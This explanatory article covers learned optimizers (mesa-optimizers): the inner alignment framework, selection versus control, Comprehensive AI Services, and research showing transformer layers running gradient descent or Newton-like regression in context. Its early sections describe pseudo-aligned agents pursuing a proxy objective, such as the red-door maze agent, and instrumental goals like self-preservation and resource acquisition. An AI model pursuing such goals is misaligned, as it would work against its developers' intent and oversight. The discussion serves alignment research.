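# Learned Optimizers That Fit Data in Context and Learned Optimizers Directed at World States

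## Two kinds of learned optimizer and the safety claim they bear on

A learned optimizer, also called a mesa-optimizer, is a trained machine-learning model that, when it runs, searches a space of candidates for those that score well on some objective. The term comes from research on AI safety, where the concern is that training may produce a model that searches for ways to bring about something its developers didn't intend. Not every learned optimizer fits this description. Some small networks only fit a regression line to the numbers in their input and output a prediction. Other learned optimizers compare possible actions by the situations they lead to. The difference between fitting data and steering toward states of the world matters for Comprehensive AI Services, a proposal that general AI capability can come safely from many systems that each do a bounded job.

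### Training and what happens after it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The weights start out random, so the network's outputs are useless before training. To train it, the developers choose a score, such as the average error on a set of examples, and a procedure that improves the score. Gradient descent, the usual procedure, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the error, moves every weight slightly in the direction that helps, and repeats this many times. The developers specify only the score, the data and the general shape of the network, so nobody writes the algorithm that the trained network runs.

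A network's weights usually stay fixed after training. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output with its weights fixed. Even with fixed weights, some networks improve at a task as they read more of their input. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) describes this in-context learning as learning that happens while the network processes a sequence, without changes to its parameters and without explicit training to learn this way.

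Suppose the input consists of the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 7), followed by a lone 4, and the network answers with a number near 9. If we change the pairs to (1, 3), (2, 6) and (3, 9), the network answers 12 for the same 4, although its weights haven't changed. Somewhere in the forward pass, the network has turned the examples into a rule and applied it. One way it could do this is by running an optimization procedure on the examples.

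### What makes a system an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition of an optimizer. An optimizer is a system that internally searches through a space of possible "outputs, policies, plans, strategies, or similar" for elements that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights, and so is a planning algorithm that searches through possible plans and picks a good one.

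On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm. The optimizer is the person who searched through possible designs for one that would hold water. Hubinger and colleagues put ordinary image classifiers in the same category as the bottle cap, because training has optimized them for low error but they generally do not optimize anything themselves.

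The bottle cap example comes from an earlier post by Filan, *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which credits Abram Demski with the idea. The post argues against defining optimization by results, so that a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle cap meets that definition. It could be excluded as too simple, because "rigid object of a certain shape" describes it better than "optimizer" does, so Filan added a harder case. His liver is complicated, and he would earn no money without it, but it would be odd to say that it optimizes his bank balance. He concluded that a good definition should refer to the algorithm inside the system, ideally so that one could check for optimization without running the system. In a later review of the post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had produced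 such a definition.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to establish whether a given model is an optimizer, because no general and precise definition of the term exists and networks are hard to interpret. Much of the disagreement over particular networks stems from this difficulty.

### Two objectives in one system

Training that produces an optimizer involves two optimizations. The training procedure is the base optimizer, and the score it improves is the base objective. The trained network is the mesa-optimizer. "Mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta" because the network is one level below the base optimizer, whereas a meta-optimizer would be one level above it. The criterion the network uses in its own search is the mesa-objective, or internal objective. The term "mesa-optimizer" means only that the network as a whole implements a search, not that it contains a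 separate agent.

Programmers write the base objective, while the internal objective is whatever criterion happened to give good results during training. After training, the network's outputs depend only on the internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment" for the problem of closing the gap between the two objectives. Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a base objective that matches what the programmers intend.

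Their example of a mismatch is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An alternative objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise. The two always agree in the training mazes, so rewards during training can't distinguish them. The agent is then put in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If it goes to the doors, it is robustly aligned. If it navigates just as skillfully to the red objects, it is pseudo-aligned, because its objective matched the base objective on the training data but not in the new maze. It may also fail to find its way, which is a more familiar and less worrying failure because an incompetent agent does not pursue the wrong thing effectively.

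In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger used a similar maze, with a green arrow at the exit, to explain why the definition depends on a system's internals. Three systems could behave identically in training: an agent that heads for the exit, an agent that heads for the arrow, and a network that has no objective and follows a collection of rules of thumb. Watching them in training would not tell them apart, but they would behave differently in a larger maze with the arrow in the middle. On his account, the inductive bias of the training procedure determines which of them it produces. Inductive bias is the procedure's tendency to favor some internal arrangements, such as simpler ones, over others that perform equally well.

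An inner alignment failure can occur in a network that only fits lines to data. The base objective might penalize the absolute size of the network's errors, while the internal objective penalizes their squares. The two mostly agree, but they diverge when the data contain an outlier, because squaring gives it too much weight. This is as much a gap between base and internal objectives as the red door example, and its direct result is a somewhat worse prediction. Whether such a gap is dangerous depends on what the objective is about, which the definition does not specify.

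### What is searched, what is scored and what changes

The phrase "outputs, policies, plans, strategies, or similar" is deliberately broad. It covers anything from a single number to a campaign, and the definition does not require the objective to concern the world outside the system. Hubinger and colleagues' safety concern is narrower. They worry that a system might take extreme actions, outside the scope of its intended behavior, to maximize its internal objective, and they are particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures "generalize to the real world". They also assume that search gives a system a coherent objective, though they remark in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. A network can therefore satisfy the definition without giving much cause for the worry that motivated it.

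Three questions help to place a given case. What are the candidates? What does the score depend on? What does the chosen candidate change?

Take the first set of pairs again, (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 7), and a network that searches for the best line through zero, *y* = *wx*. Its candidates are values of the slope *w*. Its score is the sum of the squared errors, and lower is better:

error(*w*) = (2 − *w*)² + (4 − 2*w*)² + (7 − 3*w*)²

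A slope of 1 gives an error of 21, a slope of 2 gives 1, and a slope of 2.2 gives 0.36. The best slope is about 2.21, which predicts 8.9 for an input of 4. The score depends only on the three pairs, so no event outside the network could make a slope of 1 fit them better. The choice of slope changes one number in the output. A network like this is a data-fitting optimizer, meaning its candidates are models of the input data and its score is how well they fit.

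The maze agent, if it plans, gives different answers. Its candidates are routes. To score a route it needs some model of the maze that predicts where the route ends, and the score depends on what is there:

score(route) = 1 if the predicted end point is a door, and 0 otherwise

Here the ranking of routes depends on facts about the world, because moving a door changes which route is best. Taking the chosen route also moves the agent, which changes what it can reach next. This is an outcome-directed optimizer: its candidates are actions or plans, and their scores depend on the states they are expected to bring about.

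The second question, about the score, decides which of the two kinds an optimizer is. The question about effects has to stay separate, because the answer to one does not determine the answer to the other. A planner in a simulated maze is outcome-directed but changes only the simulation. A forecast comes from fitting data, but it can change what it forecasts if enough people read it and act on it.

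### Selection and control

Another way to divide optimizers is easy to confuse with this one. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) responded to the definition above by arguing that "optimization" covers two rather different things, selection and control. The typical case of selection is an algorithm such as simulated annealing, a standard search method. It constructs a candidate, gets feedback on how good the candidate is, and tries again, often many times. Bad candidates along the way waste only computing time, because only the final output counts.

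A heat-seeking missile is an example of control. It takes readings from its sensors, adjusts its fins and takes more readings. It follows exactly one path, and each adjustment affects which paths remain open. It cannot compare completed flights. To judge how well it optimized, an observer has to imagine flights that did not happen, which makes the judgment much more subjective than for a search algorithm.

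The 2019 definition covers selection and leaves control out. Excluding bottle caps seems right, but Demski points out that the definition also excludes much more capable things. A thermostat corrects the temperature without comparing options. A plant is something like a very complicated thermostat, and it achieves a good deal in a difficult environment with no target represented anywhere inside it. A guided missile may even have a simple model of where its target is going, but it still does not count if it computes its course from a formula rather than by search (Demski is not sure how real missiles work). Demski thinks that systems become agent-like before they begin to search, and that a controller without any search could be severely misaligned, though it would not explicitly plan a betrayal.

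Selection and control often occur together. A chess program faces a control problem, because it plays one real game in which every move counts, but it chooses each move by selection, examining a great many possible continuations. According to Demski, the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. Such a search runs on a model of the environment and can do no better than the model allows, while the controller's results depend on the real environment. Ngo (2026), in *On Goal-Models*, applies the distinction to people. A rocket locked on a target only checks whether it is on course and corrects, but a high-school student who wants to run a major company is too far from the goal for that and must first choose between plans by how likely each is to work.

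The multi-armed bandit problem is a borderline case between selection and control. A player faces several slot machines with unknown odds and has to find out which pays best by playing them. Demski classes the problem as control because a player who tries a bad machine learns something about it but also loses real money. It resembles selection because the machines do not change, so past choices do not affect how good later ones are.

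None of this settles whether a system aims at fitting data or at a state of the world. All four combinations exist:

| | Success means fitting data | Success means reaching a state of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Comparing many slopes and keeping the one with the least error | Comparing chess moves by the positions to which they lead |
| Control | Nudging a running estimate after each new measurement | Holding a room at 20 degrees |

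Evidence that a network contains a search is therefore not evidence that it steers toward anything outside itself, and a network without a search may still steer. The distinctions in the table are less firm than they look. Demski ended by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system more than two types of system, and admitted to still being somewhat confused.

### The claim about bounded services

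Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) as an alternative to the picture of advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals. In Shah's (2019) summary of the report, a service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's example is a translation system that could draw on vast knowledge of history, psychology and engineering while its only task is to turn one text into another. General capability would come from a growing collection of services, including some that develop new services. The safety claim concerns instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, which many writers on AI risk expect a capable agent to have because they help with almost any final goal. Drexler replies that they help only with goals of indefinite scope and duration. For a task that ends when a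 sentence is translated, pursuing them would waste resources, and strong optimization for the task would tend to remove that waste. A service should therefore have no use for long-term planning, and Shah adds that it should lack the usual instrumental goals unless one of them helps with the task before the bound is reached.

CAIS describes systems by the tasks they perform, whereas the theory of learned optimizers is about the algorithms inside them. A service with a narrow task can still contain a search that nobody designed. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training many separate services on restricted tasks might reduce the chance that learned optimizers arise, since they think diverse environments increase it. But a network that fits regressions has an extremely narrow task and may still be an optimizer. This raises two questions. Which of the optimizers that researchers have found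 in trained networks only fit the data in their input, and which compare actions by their consequences? And if a network's optimization does stay within one task, does that support Drexler's claim by showing that optimization can occur without far-reaching goals, or weaken it by showing that a narrow task does not prevent optimization?

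## A transformer layer that fits a regression in one forward pass

The best-understood data-fitting optimizer inside a trained network is a single layer of a simplified version of the transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. Given a few examples of inputs and outputs, the layer performs one step of gradient descent on a small regression model and outputs that model's prediction, all within one forward pass. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues wrote down weights that make a layer do this, then found that ordinary training arrives at practically the same weights. They described their trained networks as mesa-optimizers in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues.

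They also hypothesized, much more broadly, that this kind of gradient descent explains in-context learning in transformers generally. The result about single layers has held up. For deeper networks, later work has replaced plain gradient descent with faster methods as the explanation. Whether language models do anything similar is still an open question.

### What an attention layer computes

A transformer represents its input as a series of tokens, each a list of numbers. In a language model a token stands for a word or part of a word, but in these experiments it holds one example, with the input *x* followed by the output *y*. The last token holds the query, an input whose output the network has to predict. Each layer revises all the tokens and passes them to the next.

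An attention layer is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token by three weight matrices to get three lists of numbers, called the token's query, key and value. To update token *j*, the layer takes the dot product of *j*'s query with the key of every token *i*, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The dot product determines how much of *i*'s value goes into the update. The layer adds up these contributions, multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix, *P*, and adds the result to token *j*.

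Standard transformers also apply a function called softmax, which turns the dot products into positive shares that add up to 1. Von Oswald and colleagues left softmax out. What remains is linear self-attention:

*e*ⱼ ← *e*ⱼ + *P* Σᵢ *v*ᵢ (*k*ᵢ · *q*ⱼ)

Here *e*ⱼ is the token, *q*ⱼ is its query, and *k*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are the keys and values of the tokens that the layer attends to.

### Why attention and gradient descent coincide

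On the regression side, the model is *y* = *Wx*, where *W* is a matrix of weights, or a single slope if *x* and *y* are single numbers. The loss over *N* examples is half the average squared error:

*L*(*W*) = (1/2*N*) Σᵢ ‖*Wx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ‖²

One step of gradient descent with step size η changes *W* by

Δ*W* = −(η/*N*) Σᵢ (*Wx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) *x*ᵢᵀ

Each example contributes its current error multiplied by its input. The purpose of the step is to improve a prediction for some new input *x*, and the step changes that prediction by Δ*W* times *x*. Written out, the change is

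Δ*W x* = (η/*N*) Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *Wx*ᵢ)(*x*ᵢ · *x*)

This is a sum of the examples' errors, each weighted by the dot product of that example's input and the new input. Linear self-attention computes a sum of the same form. If the keys are the example inputs, the query is the new input and the values are the errors, the attention layer produces the change in prediction without computing Δ*W*.

Proposition 1 of the paper gives the matrices explicitly. The key and query matrices copy the *x* part of a token and erase the *y* part. The value matrix erases the *x* part and replaces the *y* part with the error *W*₀*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ, where *W*₀ is the regression model's starting point. *P* multiplies the result by η/*N*. With these weights, one pass through the layer turns every token (*x*ⱼ, *y*ⱼ) into (*x*ⱼ, *y*ⱼ − Δ*Wx*ⱼ). The second part of the query token starts as the negative of the initial prediction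 and ends as the negative of the improved one, so multiplying it by −1 gives the improved prediction.

The layer therefore changes the examples as well as the query. Gradient descent normally updates the model's weights *W* and leaves the data unchanged, but keeping *W* fixed and subtracting Δ*Wx*ᵢ from each target *y*ᵢ gives the same errors. After one layer, the *y* part of each example token holds only what the model has not yet fitted. A second layer can take another step on that remainder, so a stack of layers can perform several steps of gradient descent.

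### The calculation by hand

For example, a model might be given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3. The rule is to double the input, so the right answer is 6. If the slope *w* starts at 0, its errors on the two pairs are −2 and −4. Multiplying each error by its input gives −2 and −8, and their average, −5, is the gradient. A step of size 0.4 raises *w* by 0.4 × 5 = 2, and a slope of 2 predicts 6.

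The attention layer reaches 6 without computing a slope. The dot products of the example inputs with the query are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and the layer uses them to weight the targets:

(0.4/2)(2 · 3 + 4 · 6) = 0.2 × 30 = 6

One step is enough here because 0.4 is the ideal step size for these inputs. With a step size of 0.2, the first step gives a slope of 1 and a prediction of 3. The errors are now −1 and −2, so the gradient is −2.5, and the second step raises the slope to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5.

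Two attention layers do the same. The first turns the example tokens (1, 2) and (2, 4) into (1, 1) and (2, 2), since a slope of 1 accounts for half of each target. It also turns the query token (3, 0) into (3, −3). The second layer adds (0.2/2)(1 · 3 + 2 · 6) = 1.5 to the prediction, raising it from 3 to 4.5. A third layer would raise it to 5.25, and each further layer would halve the remaining error.

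### What training finds

The proposition shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on randomly generated regression tasks. In most experiments, each task had ten random weights of its own and ten examples, each with ten input numbers between −1 and 1. They computed the outputs from the task's weights without adding noise. The base objective was the squared error of the query prediction, averaged over tasks. No task repeated during training, so the layer could not succeed by memorizing answers.

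They compared the trained layer with a constructed one, whose weights came from Proposition 1 and whose step size they had tuned on 10,000 tasks. On 10,000 validation tasks, they measured the difference between the two layers' predictions and how each prediction responded to small changes in the query input. Both layers' predictions are linear in the query, so these sensitivities are the weights of the regression model that each layer has in effect fitted. The two layers agreed almost perfectly on both measures.

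Different algorithms can give the same answers, so the researchers also compared the weights of the trained and constructed layers. A linear layer's output stays the same if one of its matrix products doubles and the other halves, so they first rescaled the weights to correct for this. They then averaged the two sets of weights. An average of two unrelated solutions would usually perform badly, but this one had the same loss as the two original layers. The match is also visible in plots of the rescaled matrices.

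The trained layer also failed where gradient descent fails. On inputs from a wider range than in training, the losses of both rose together, because a step size tuned for small inputs is too large for big ones. Suppose the layer in the example above, with step size 0.4, receives the pairs (2, 4) and (4, 8), which follow the same doubling rule. For the query 3 it computes (0.4/2)(4 · 6 + 8 · 12) = 24 instead of 6. This corresponds to a slope of 8, which fits the two pairs far worse than the initial slope of 0. The layer does not check whether the step reduced the error, and its step size is fixed in the weights, so it cannot adjust the step to suit larger inputs.

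The researchers also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although they had trained it to be applied only once. At first both the layer and ordinary gradient descent diverged, because each had a step size that was best for a single step. When the researchers multiplied each update by 0.75, both reduced the loss steadily and at the same rate over 50 steps. For this one layer, then, the evidence covers the weights, the answers and the failures, which is much more than researchers usually have when they ask which algorithm a network runs.

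### Deeper networks use faster methods

Plain gradient descent no longer describes trained networks well once they have several linear attention layers, because these networks generally had lower losses than the same number of gradient steps.

Plain gradient descent is slow when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. Suppose the curvature is 10 in one direction and 1 in another. A step size of 0.1 removes all the error in the steep direction in one step, but only a tenth of the error in the shallow one. A larger step size would reduce the shallow error faster, but at 0.2 or above, each step overshoots so far in the steep direction that the error there no longer shrinks.

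Von Oswald and colleagues found that their deeper networks reduce this imbalance. In addition to the gradient step, each layer changes the inputs themselves:

*x*ⱼ ← (*I* − γ*XX*ᵀ) *x*ⱼ

Here *X* contains all the example inputs, *I* is the identity matrix, and γ is a single number. The transformation shrinks the inputs most in the directions where the examples vary most. A curvature of λ becomes λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.05, curvatures of 10 and 1 become 2.5 and about 0.9. The ratio between them falls from 10 to less than 3, so a single step size works tolerably for both. GD++ is the paper's name for gradient descent with this correction.

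GD++ matched the deeper networks far better than plain gradient descent. For a network that applied one layer twice, the match was nearly perfect, and averaging the trained and constructed weights worked again. For tasks with 25 examples, the trained value of γ was 0.099. This is close to the value that best evens out the curvatures, and the ratio between them rises sharply when γ is just above 0.1. For a network with five separate layers, the researchers had to tune a step size and a γ for every layer. Predictions then agreed almost perfectly, but the averaged weights performed worse than either original. The five-layer network's behavior therefore supports GD++, but its weights don't provide the additional evidence that the single layer's did.

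Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) independently reached a related result in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* They proposed that a transformer encodes a smaller model in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and updates this model as examples come in. Their construction is more complicated and needs several layers for one gradient step on one example, but their experiments used standard transformers with softmax. The algorithm that best matched the networks' predictions depended on depth. Networks with one layer came closest to a single gradient step, although the match was poor. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, which fits the data while keeping the weights small. With eight or more layers, the predictions matched ordinary least squares, the exact best fit.

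Akyürek and colleagues also looked for traces of the calculation inside a 16-layer network. They trained small auxiliary networks, called probes, to read particular quantities from its activations. The sum of each input times its output, which both gradient descent and the exact solution require, became readable around layer 7, and the fitted weights around layer 12. Probes can find information that a network doesn't use, so this is weaker evidence than matching weights. But a regression algorithm would compute these quantities in the same order, and the probes did much worse at recovering such sums from a network trained on a task that required no fitting.

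Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* that deep transformers do not use gradient descent at all. They compared a 12-layer transformer with Iterative Newton, a method that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. In the example above, the best slope is the sum of the products *xy* divided by the sum of the squares *x*², or 10/5. With many dimensions, this division becomes a matrix inversion, which is the hard part. Iterative Newton approximates it. To approximate 1/5, it starts with a guess *m* and replaces *m* with 2*m* − 5*m*² at each update. Starting from *m* = 0.1, the guesses are 0.15, 0.1875 and about 0.1992. The table compares the predictions for the query 3 with those of gradient descent at step size 0.2, starting from the same slope of 1.

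| Further updates | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 3 | 5.625 | 5.977 |

Each step of gradient descent halves the error, while each step of iterative Newton squares the relative error, so a relative error of 1/2 becomes 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/256.

Fu and colleagues took the transformer's activations after each layer, trained a new output stage for each, and compared the predictions with those of Iterative Newton and gradient descent. From roughly the third layer to the ninth, each layer made about as much progress as three updates of Iterative Newton. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match the transformer, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. The difference was greatest on data whose spread was 100 times larger in half of the directions than in the other half.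 Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge there, while the 12-layer transformer still performed like 21 updates of Iterative Newton. Fu and colleagues claim only that the network runs some method in the same faster class as Iterative Newton, because another method that estimates curvature showed a similar pattern.

The two accounts turned out to be closer than they seemed. In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024), Vladymyrov, von Oswald, Sandler and colleagues proved that GD++ itself converges at the rate typical of Newton's method. Repeatedly correcting the inputs approximates the matrix inverse that Iterative Newton computes. Fu and colleagues noted in a revision that this supports their position. Both groups' evidence therefore suggests that deep networks use methods that account for curvature rather than plain gradient descent.

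Vladymyrov and colleagues also proved that every layer of every linear transformer maintains the weights of an implicit linear regression model. The theorem follows from the architecture, so it also applies to untrained networks, and finding these weights is not evidence that a network has learned to fit anything. Training produces a sequence of updates that improves the weights from layer to layer. When the researchers trained on data with varying amounts of noise, the updates also included a term resembling momentum, which carries part of the previous update forward, and a rescaling that shrank the predictions when the outputs were noisy. This learned method beat GD++ and several standard baselines.

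*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) helped to establish that the optimal weights for a single linear layer perform one gradient step with a preconditioner, a fixed rescaling of directions suited to the training data. For classification, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* that linear attention combined with simple nonlinear layers can approximate a second-order method for logistic regression. This result again shows only that such weights exist and does not establish whether training finds them.

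### From regression networks to language models

A language model differs from these networks in its parts, its input and its training. Von Oswald and colleagues examined some of the differences in parts and input. A single softmax attention layer could not match a gradient step. Two attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation with separate weights, came considerably closer because together they largely cancelled the distortion from softmax. Layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales the numbers in each token, also made the match worse. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) showed that softmax attention approaches linear attention as prompts become very long, and applied this result to in-context regression. This weakens the objection that these networks lack softmax, at least for long inputs.

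Real text also doesn't combine each input and its output in one token. When the researchers put inputs and outputs in separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to copy each pair into one token in its first layer and perform one gradient step in its second. Most tasks aren't linear either, but transformers contain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform each token separately and nonlinearly. With an MLP before the attention layer, the network fitted sine waves by performing a gradient step on a linear model of the transformed inputs. The researchers used small networks and expected their findings to explain "a limited part of a complex process".

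The difference in training is harder to overcome. The regression networks were trained only on in-context regression, whereas a language model is trained to predict text, and its ability to learn from examples is a by-product. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected that researchers had turned results about what transformers can do with suitable weights into claims about what language models actually do. They tested the stronger claim on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights.

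A gradient step on a batch of examples uses the average error, so the order of the examples makes no difference. In one test, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied considerably, and more than they did after training on the same examples with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, two variants of gradient descent that can depend on order. This is good evidence against the batch version of the hypothesis. It is less decisive against related methods, because each token in a language model can draw only on earlier tokens. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, analyses of this setting lead to an online version of gradient descent, which handles examples in sequence and may never settle on the best fit.

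In another test, Shen and colleagues compared putting examples in the prompt with training the model on the same examples by gradient descent and then leaving them out of the prompt. The two methods differed clearly in accuracy and in which words the model assigned high probability. On the news task, training on eight examples reached only 42% accuracy. Training on 512 reached 69%, which was comparable to what prompting achieved with far fewer examples. The researchers suspect that the prompt helps the model recognize a task it has already learned.

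This comparison mainly addresses the claim that in-context learning is equivalent to training the language model's own weights, which von Oswald and colleagues did not make. Their hypothesis is about training a small implicit model somewhere inside the network. Shen and colleagues also tried to test that hypothesis by training only selected parts of one layer. They again found a gap, but they acknowledge that they could not search everywhere an implicit model might be.

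Shen and colleagues' argument from sparsity is weaker. In the construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero for a model of LLaMA's size, and the real matrices are far less sparse. But von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only certain products of the matrices need to match the construction. Matrices full of nonzero entries can have a product that is mostly zeros, so counting zeros in the individual matrices can't rule out a match. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

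Newer work has mostly moved on from asking whether language models run gradient descent, and one line of research measures what they can fit. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion weights up to 49 numerical examples from randomly generated functions with one to four inputs. They compared the models' errors with those of Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that is optimal when its assumptions match how the functions were generated, and with the expected error from copying the output of the nearest example. The models' errors were generally close to the optimum and well below those of copying. Models trained on text can therefore fit new numerical functions well in context, but the experiment does not show how they do it, because many algorithms would produce similar errors.

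Another line of work offers a more general mechanism. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that when an attention layer feeds into an MLP, context has mathematically the same effect as a small change to the MLP's weights. For example, suppose the attention layer outputs 3 without context and 4 with it, and the MLP multiplies its input by 6. The result with context is 24, and the MLP would also produce 24 without context if its weight were 8.

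This equivalence doesn't depend on training the network for regression, so it fits language models more naturally than the 2023 construction does. For the same reason, we can infer less about optimization from it. As the example shows, a weight change can replace the context without reducing any error. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extended the result to a more realistic transformer block and left analyzing models trained on language to future work.

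Language models can improve their answers when the prompt includes earlier attempts and a rating of each. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) extends the gradient-descent interpretation to such prompts. It constructs attention weights that combine the attempts in proportion to their ratings, much as a standard algorithm for learning from rewards does. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions, so for language models it has much the same status as the regression construction.

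By 2026 the early papers had become the textbook treatment of a simplified problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, presents the single gradient step as a lemma and notes that the regression setting "deliberately removes language semantics". *Beyond the Black Box* still lists the mechanism of in-context learning in language models as an open question. Language models probably contain some machinery for fitting patterns in their input, given how well they do it, but there is little evidence that this machinery is gradient descent or any other single optimization method.

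### What the layer searches, scores and changes

For the trained regression layer, the candidates are weight matrices for a linear model, each with ten numbers in the main experiments. The layer never stores the matrix it arrives at. The matrix exists only in how the prediction depends on the query, so the researchers had to recover it from the prediction's sensitivities to the query.

The score is the squared error on the examples in the context. It differs slightly from the base objective, which is the error on the query averaged over many tasks. The layer applies a fixed update that lowers the error on data like its training data. It doesn't compute the score or compare one matrix with another, which is one reason some people hesitate to call it an optimizer. Either way, the score depends only on the numbers in the input.

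The layer changes one prediction. It also changes the example tokens, but those changes disappear when the forward pass ends, and the layer processes the next input with the same weights and the same starting point *W*₀.

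## Sequence models that refit a regression at every token

The 2023 regression layer received its examples already paired and had to answer a single query. A language model instead reads one token at a time and predicts the next one at every point, so each token is first something to predict and then evidence for later predictions. A network that fits a regression to this sequence has to refit it at every token. Some networks learn to do this from next-token training alone. In others, programmers have written the regression into the layer. Built-in layers of this kind now make up about three quarters of the layers in some of the largest open-weight language models.

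### Predicting a simulated system

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and a partly different group of colleagues trained transformers on sequences from simulated dynamical systems. In the simplest kind, the state *s* is a list of numbers, and multiplying it by a matrix *W* gives the next state, apart from some noise:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *W s*ₜ + noise

The researchers drew a new random *W* for every sequence and never showed it to the network. The base objective was the squared error of the next-state predictions, summed over the sequence. To predict well, the network had to estimate *W* from the states it had read so far.

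With single numbers in place of lists, the sequence 1, 2, 4 contains two examples of the system's behavior, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the final 4 is the query. A slope of 2 fits both examples and predicts 8. Once the 8 arrives, (4, 8) becomes a third example. In general, if Φ is the estimate of *W*, the regression loss at time *t* is the cumulative squared error

*L*ₜ(Φ) = ½ Σᵢ ‖*s*ᵢ₊₁ − Φ*s*ᵢ‖²

where the sum runs over all the transitions so far. The hypothesis was that the trained network lowers this loss inside its forward pass.

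The regression needs pairs of consecutive states, but each token holds only one state. The first attention layer forms the pairs by copying the previous token's state into the current token, much as it did in the earlier experiment with separate tokens for inputs and outputs. To check this, the researchers trained linear probes on the first layer's output. At position 50, a probe could recover state 49 almost perfectly, but the error rose quickly for earlier states. When the network saw only part of each state, probes could recover observations as far back as position 46. This makes sense because one partial observation may not determine the next. For example, predicting where a ball will go requires its speed, which can be worked out from two successive positions but not from one. For nonlinear systems, the early multilayer perceptrons learned features that resembled those of the simulated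 system, which left a linear problem for the later layers.

### How the later layers reduce the error

The evidence is clearest for a single linear attention layer that receives ready-made pairs. After next-token training, the layer performed one step of gradient descent on *L*ₜ almost exactly, as did the layer trained on separate regression tasks. Training also set the step size and the starting estimate of *W*.

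The weights of a six-layer linear network were so regular that 16 numbers per attention head could replace 3,200 with almost no change in performance. But the resulting formula was hard to interpret, so the researchers used probes again. They used one set to predict the next state from each layer's activations, and the predictions were better in deeper layers and with longer sequences. They used another set to recover the current state multiplied by an approximate matrix inverse, the correction that lets a single gradient step reach the least-squares solution. Recovery of this quantity also improved with depth. Standard transformers, with softmax and multilayer perceptrons, showed the same two trends.

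The matrix inverse result is stronger evidence than the next-state test, which almost any predictor that improves from layer to layer would pass. A comparison of errors also supports it. As sequences grew longer, the errors of standard transformers with three and seven layers fell almost exactly as they did for three and seven steps of the constructed algorithm, which the researchers had tuned to predict well, not to resemble the networks. However, nobody has matched the weights of a complete transformer to the constructed algorithm, as has been done for the single layer.

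The main rival explanation is the induction head, a circuit that finds the past tokens most similar to the current one and copies what came after them. This lookup depends on the nonlinearity of softmax, so the researchers replaced the softmax layers one at a time with linear layers trained to imitate them. When the states contained enough numbers, this made little difference except in the first layer, which does the copying. Lookup also becomes less accurate as states get longer, because close matches become rare, while the accuracy of least squares barely drops. Regression is therefore the better explanation for these simulated systems, though lookup may matter more in natural language, which contains many exact repetitions.

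### The same mechanism on few-shot tasks

The researchers then gave the trained networks ordinary regression problems, written as alternating inputs and outputs (*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂ and so on). The networks had never trained on labeled examples, but their errors fell as the number of examples grew. An optimizer that arose from one narrow task could therefore be used on another, as long as the new task also consisted of data to fit.

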